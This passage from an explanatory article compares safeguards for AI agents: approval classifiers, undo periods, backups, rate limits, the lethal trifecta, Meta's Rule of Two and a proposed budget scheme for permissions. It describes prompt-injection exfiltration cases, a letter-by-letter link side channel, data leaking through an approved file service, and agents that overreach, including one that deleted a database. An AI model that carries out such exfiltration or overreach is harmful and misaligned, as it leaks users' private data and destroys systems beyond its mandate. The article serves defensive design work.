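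Stating the scope in a sentence therefore seems to help more than improving the classifier, at least for honest mistakes. However, the sentences came from the benchmark's answer key, and users writing their own would leave things out. Some classifiers also identified a rule but failed to apply it. In one run with the scope stated, Codex's classifier approved 16 of 30 medium-risk actions that it had rated as poorly authorised, usually because the damage seemed limited or reversible.

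The evidence that classifiers protect against prompt injection is weaker than it appears. In an evaluation that Anthropic commissioned, none of 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models in automatic mode. But the average success rate against its latest models without the classifier was only 0.09%, so the models provided nearly all of the protection. The evaluation also used attacks fixed in advance, so it did not test attackers who adapt. Willison, a programmer who writes about AI security, agrees that the classifier is better than constant approval prompts but wants independent confirmation. He doubts that any version could stop an agent from running a malicious package if a project's instructions list that as a step before testing the code.

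People sometimes do at least as well as classifiers. In Yan's study, people who approved each action blocked about six percentage points more overreach than the automatic reviewer, though a gap that small could be chance. They had only 18 prompts to answer, and the actions were familiar, such as purchases and messages. Anthropic still recommends that people review an agent's actions when it makes high-stakes changes to live systems.

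### Undo, backups and rate limits

An operator can also limit losses without having to judge every action correctly. An undo period, like Railway's 48 hours, gives people time to notice a mistake. A separate backup helps even after that period ends, provided the agent's credentials cannot delete it, and such a backup saved PocketOS. Neither measure can undo the leak of a password or private file to an attacker.

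Rate limits slow down damage that takes many actions, but they don't help against a leak that takes only one. In one internal case at Anthropic, an agent tried to stop processes across roughly 2,000 pods, which are groups of running programs. A limit of ten pods a minute would have made that take more than three hours, long enough for somebody to notice. None of the studies above measured undo, backups or rate limits, so the effects of these safeguards can't be compared directly with those of approvals. Unlike approvals, they still work when the person and the classifier both make the wrong decision.

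### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

Permissions that look harmless separately can be dangerous together, and asking for approval of one action at a time does not reveal this. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, names three such permissions: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally. An attacker can plant an instruction in the untrusted content telling the agent to collect the private data and send it out. The reported attack on a GitHub assistant with a broad token used all three.

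Willison advises avoiding the combination, because nobody can reliably prevent a model from following planted instructions. He considers the outside channel the easiest of the three to remove. OpenAI's Lockdown Mode, which reached personal ChatGPT accounts in June 2026, does this by restricting outgoing network requests.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) widens the idea to cover damage as well as theft. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties:

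- it processes untrustworthy input;
- it has access to sensitive systems or private data;
- it can change things or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three should run only under the supervision of a person or another reliable check. An operator could let an email assistant read only mail from trusted senders, run it in a test environment with no real data, or have a person check each draft to a new recipient.

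Willison (2025) objected to the rule in *New prompt injection papers*, pointing out that untrusted input and the power to change things can do harm without any private data. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that "sensitive systems" covers anything whose disruption would matter to the user, so an agent without access to such systems can change only things that don't matter. Meta nevertheless relabelled the two-property combinations from "safe" to "lower risk". Ayzenberg's reply answers the objection, but the rule then depends on somebody deciding correctly which systems matter.

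Closing the outside channel is also difficult. Claude's web tool blocked addresses that the model had made up but allowed links on pages it had already fetched. A researcher built a site with a link for each letter of the alphabet, and Claude spelled out private details by choosing which links to follow. Anthropic has since closed the gap. In another case, an agent could connect only to approved addresses, but one of them was Anthropic's file service, where an attacker with an account could collect the stolen files.

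The most serious objection to the Rule of Two is that many useful agents need all three properties, so they still require human approval, which has the weaknesses described above. Meta acknowledges that a user may confirm a warning blindly and that some background tasks do not fit the rule. The rule also doesn't cover an agent's own mistakes. The PocketOS agent could reach a sensitive system and change it, but nobody had fed it untrusted text, so it could have satisfied the rule and still deleted the database. The rule is a good test of when an agent must not run without supervision, but, as Meta says, it doesn't replace least privilege.

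### Elastic least privilege

Some access-management products already raise a person's or an agent's permissions for a limited time. The time limit removes permissions that somebody would otherwise forget to withdraw, but it doesn't restrict what the person or agent does with them before they expire.

Elastic least privilege, which Parkinson and colleagues proposed in October 2026, adds a price. A program outside the model, the issuer, grants and withdraws the agent's credentials under five limits:

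- The baseline is the small set of permissions that the agent always holds.
- The envelope is the most it can obtain without a change of policy by its owner.
- The ceiling lists operations and combinations that it may never hold, including Meta's three properties together.
- A lease ends each extra permission after a set time. In the paper's example, the maximum is 60 minutes for reading and 20 for writing.
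- The budget pays for extra permissions by the minute and refills gradually. When it reaches zero, the agent drops back to its baseline.

The agent can see the price of each tool before choosing one, and it can return a permission early to save budget.

#### The price of a permission

Each extra permission has a weight *w* for its power: 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administering. A multiplier *s* then raises the price as the session approaches a forbidden combination. If φ is the share of that combination that the agent already holds, including the permission it is asking for,

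*s* = 1 / (1 − φ).

With one of the three properties in the Rule of Two, φ = 1/3 and *s* = 1 / (2/3) = 1.5. With two, φ = 2/3 and *s* = 1 / (1/3) = 3. With all three, *s* would be infinite, so the issuer refuses the request. The properties last for the whole session, even after the agent returns the permission that introduced them, because private text the agent has read stays in its context.

Repeated requests cost more. Each permission has a factor *h*, which starts at 1 and rises by 0.25 for every earlier request. That increase halves every 30 minutes. The full cost per minute is

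*ρ* = *s* × (*h*₁*w*₁ + *h*₂*w*₂ + …),

with one term for each extra permission the agent holds.

Suppose a user asks an agent to fix a failing build in a public repository. The agent's baseline lets it read public issues, which are untrusted input, so it starts with one property. It requests permission to read the code, spends six minutes finding the fault, and then requests permission to write. Writing to a public repository is an outside action, so the session now has two properties. Because the agent made its first request six minutes earlier, *h* for writing is 1 + 0.25 × 2^(−6/30), or about 1.22.

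| Stage | Cost per minute | Cost of six minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the code | 1.5 × (1 × 1) = 1.5 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 3 × (1 × 1 + 1.22 × 3) ≈ 14 | 84 |

The agent returns both permissions when it finishes, having used about 93 units in total. If it had asked for both at the start and kept them for 20 minutes, it would have used 3 × (1 + 3) × 20 = 240 units. The example budget holds 600 units and refills at five a minute, so it covers either plan, but the cautious one leaves more for later tasks.

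#### What happens under attack

In the paper's other example, a planted instruction makes the agent collect private code and publish it. The agent requests access to one private repository a minute, and its budget use climbs from 3.5 to 49.3 units a minute by the eighth. The ninth would exceed the budget, so the issuer refers it to the owner. The owner sees a single request that grows to cover 22 private repositories, although the task was to summarize issues. About ten minutes later the budget runs out and the agent loses access to all eight repositories.

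By then the agent has held private code for up to 18 minutes, which is plenty of time to copy it. The ceiling prevents the leak by blocking the request to publish, however much budget remains. The budget limits how much the agent can hold and for how long, and Parkinson and colleagues accept that this bounds exposure but not harm. They want irreversible actions to be either forbidden or approved each time.

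The ceiling also blocks some legitimate work. An agent that has read public issues and private code cannot publish anything in the same session, so it needs an exception from the owner to move private code to a public repository. The issuer can count only the credentials it controls toward the ceiling, so an agent's use of a token forgotten in a file would not count.

#### An untested proposal

Elastic least privilege is a proposal, and nobody has tested how well it works in practice. Parkinson and colleagues' examples come from a short simulation whose parameters they chose to make the behaviour visible. They say it is an open question whether agents would respond to prices at all. The ToolPrivBench experiment with cost labels gives some reason to hope they would, but the labels were not tied to an actual budget.

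In the proposal, the agent's owner sets the baseline and envelope, and the organisation's security staff set the ceiling. The weights assigned to permissions could follow rankings that platforms already publish, such as GitHub's roles from Read to Admin. Parkinson and colleagues concede that the absolute numbers are arbitrary, but argue that the ordering need not be and that the issuer can enforce its limits whatever the weights. Badly chosen weights would mainly affect how often agents run out of budget and interrupt the owner, and how much access a hijacked agent can obtain within its budget.

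The labels matter more than how much of the budget each action uses. Reading a private medical file has the same weight as reading a public web page, and only the "private data" label makes it use more of the budget or brings it under the ceiling. If somebody forgets that label, the agent could read the file using little of the budget and then publish it.

Owners could also undermine the scheme. When an agent repeatedly needs the same permission, the issuer proposes adding it to the baseline, and an owner who approves every such proposal will gradually recreate the broad access the scheme was meant to replace. A developer working alone would be both owner and security staff, and could raise the budget whenever the agent used it up.
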